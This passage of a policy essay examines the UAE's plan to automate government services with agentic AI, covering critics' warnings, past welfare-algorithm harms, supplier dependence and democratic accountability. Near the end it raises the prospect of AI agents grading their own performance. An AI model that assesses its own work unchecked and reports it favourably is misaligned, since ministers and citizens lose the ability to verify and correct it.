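Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former senior UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, call the plan reckless. They argue that an AI agent can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, that a chain of automated decisions is hard to trace, and that citizens end up having to prove their innocence. Besides Robodebt and the Dutch scandal, they cite Arkansas and Idaho, where algorithms replaced nurses in assessing people's need for home care. Some severely disabled people lost 20–50% of their care before courts stopped the systems. These cases are good examples of weak oversight, but the systems were older and simpler than today's agents, so they are poor evidence of how many mistakes the UAE's agents will make.

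They also criticise the UAE for judging ministries by "speed of adoption", which they call "a vendor's metric". They leave out "quality of implementation", which is also on the full list in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026). The criticism still has some merit, because speed is much easier to measure than quality. A minister who took a class of decisions back from a faulty agent would be following the competence rule, but could look slow.

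The OECD's AI incident monitor classed the UAE's plan as a hazard, meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm, though there was no sign in April that any had occurred (OECD, *UAE Plans Massive Government Automation with Agentic AI*, 2026).

The UAE can't show whether a democracy would keep control after delegating so much. Hereditary rulers govern the country, and its partly elected Federal National Council is mainly advisory, so voters didn't authorise the plan and can't end it. The Cabinet does seem concerned about its own control. It wants at least 90% of the agentic systems to run on secure government infrastructure, and it has added rules on buying AI to the government's financial policies. This should make it harder for a foreign company to switch off a service. But the government still depends on others for parts of the work. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government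 AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reports that 17 partners joined in November. Running a supplier's model on government computers doesn't give officials the skill to check the supplier's claims about it.

Who controls the evaluation could matter even more. In April, Sheikh Mohammed said that AI would also "evaluate results" and introduce improvements in real time. If the agents that run a service also judge how well it is running, ministers will need a separate test to check those judgments.
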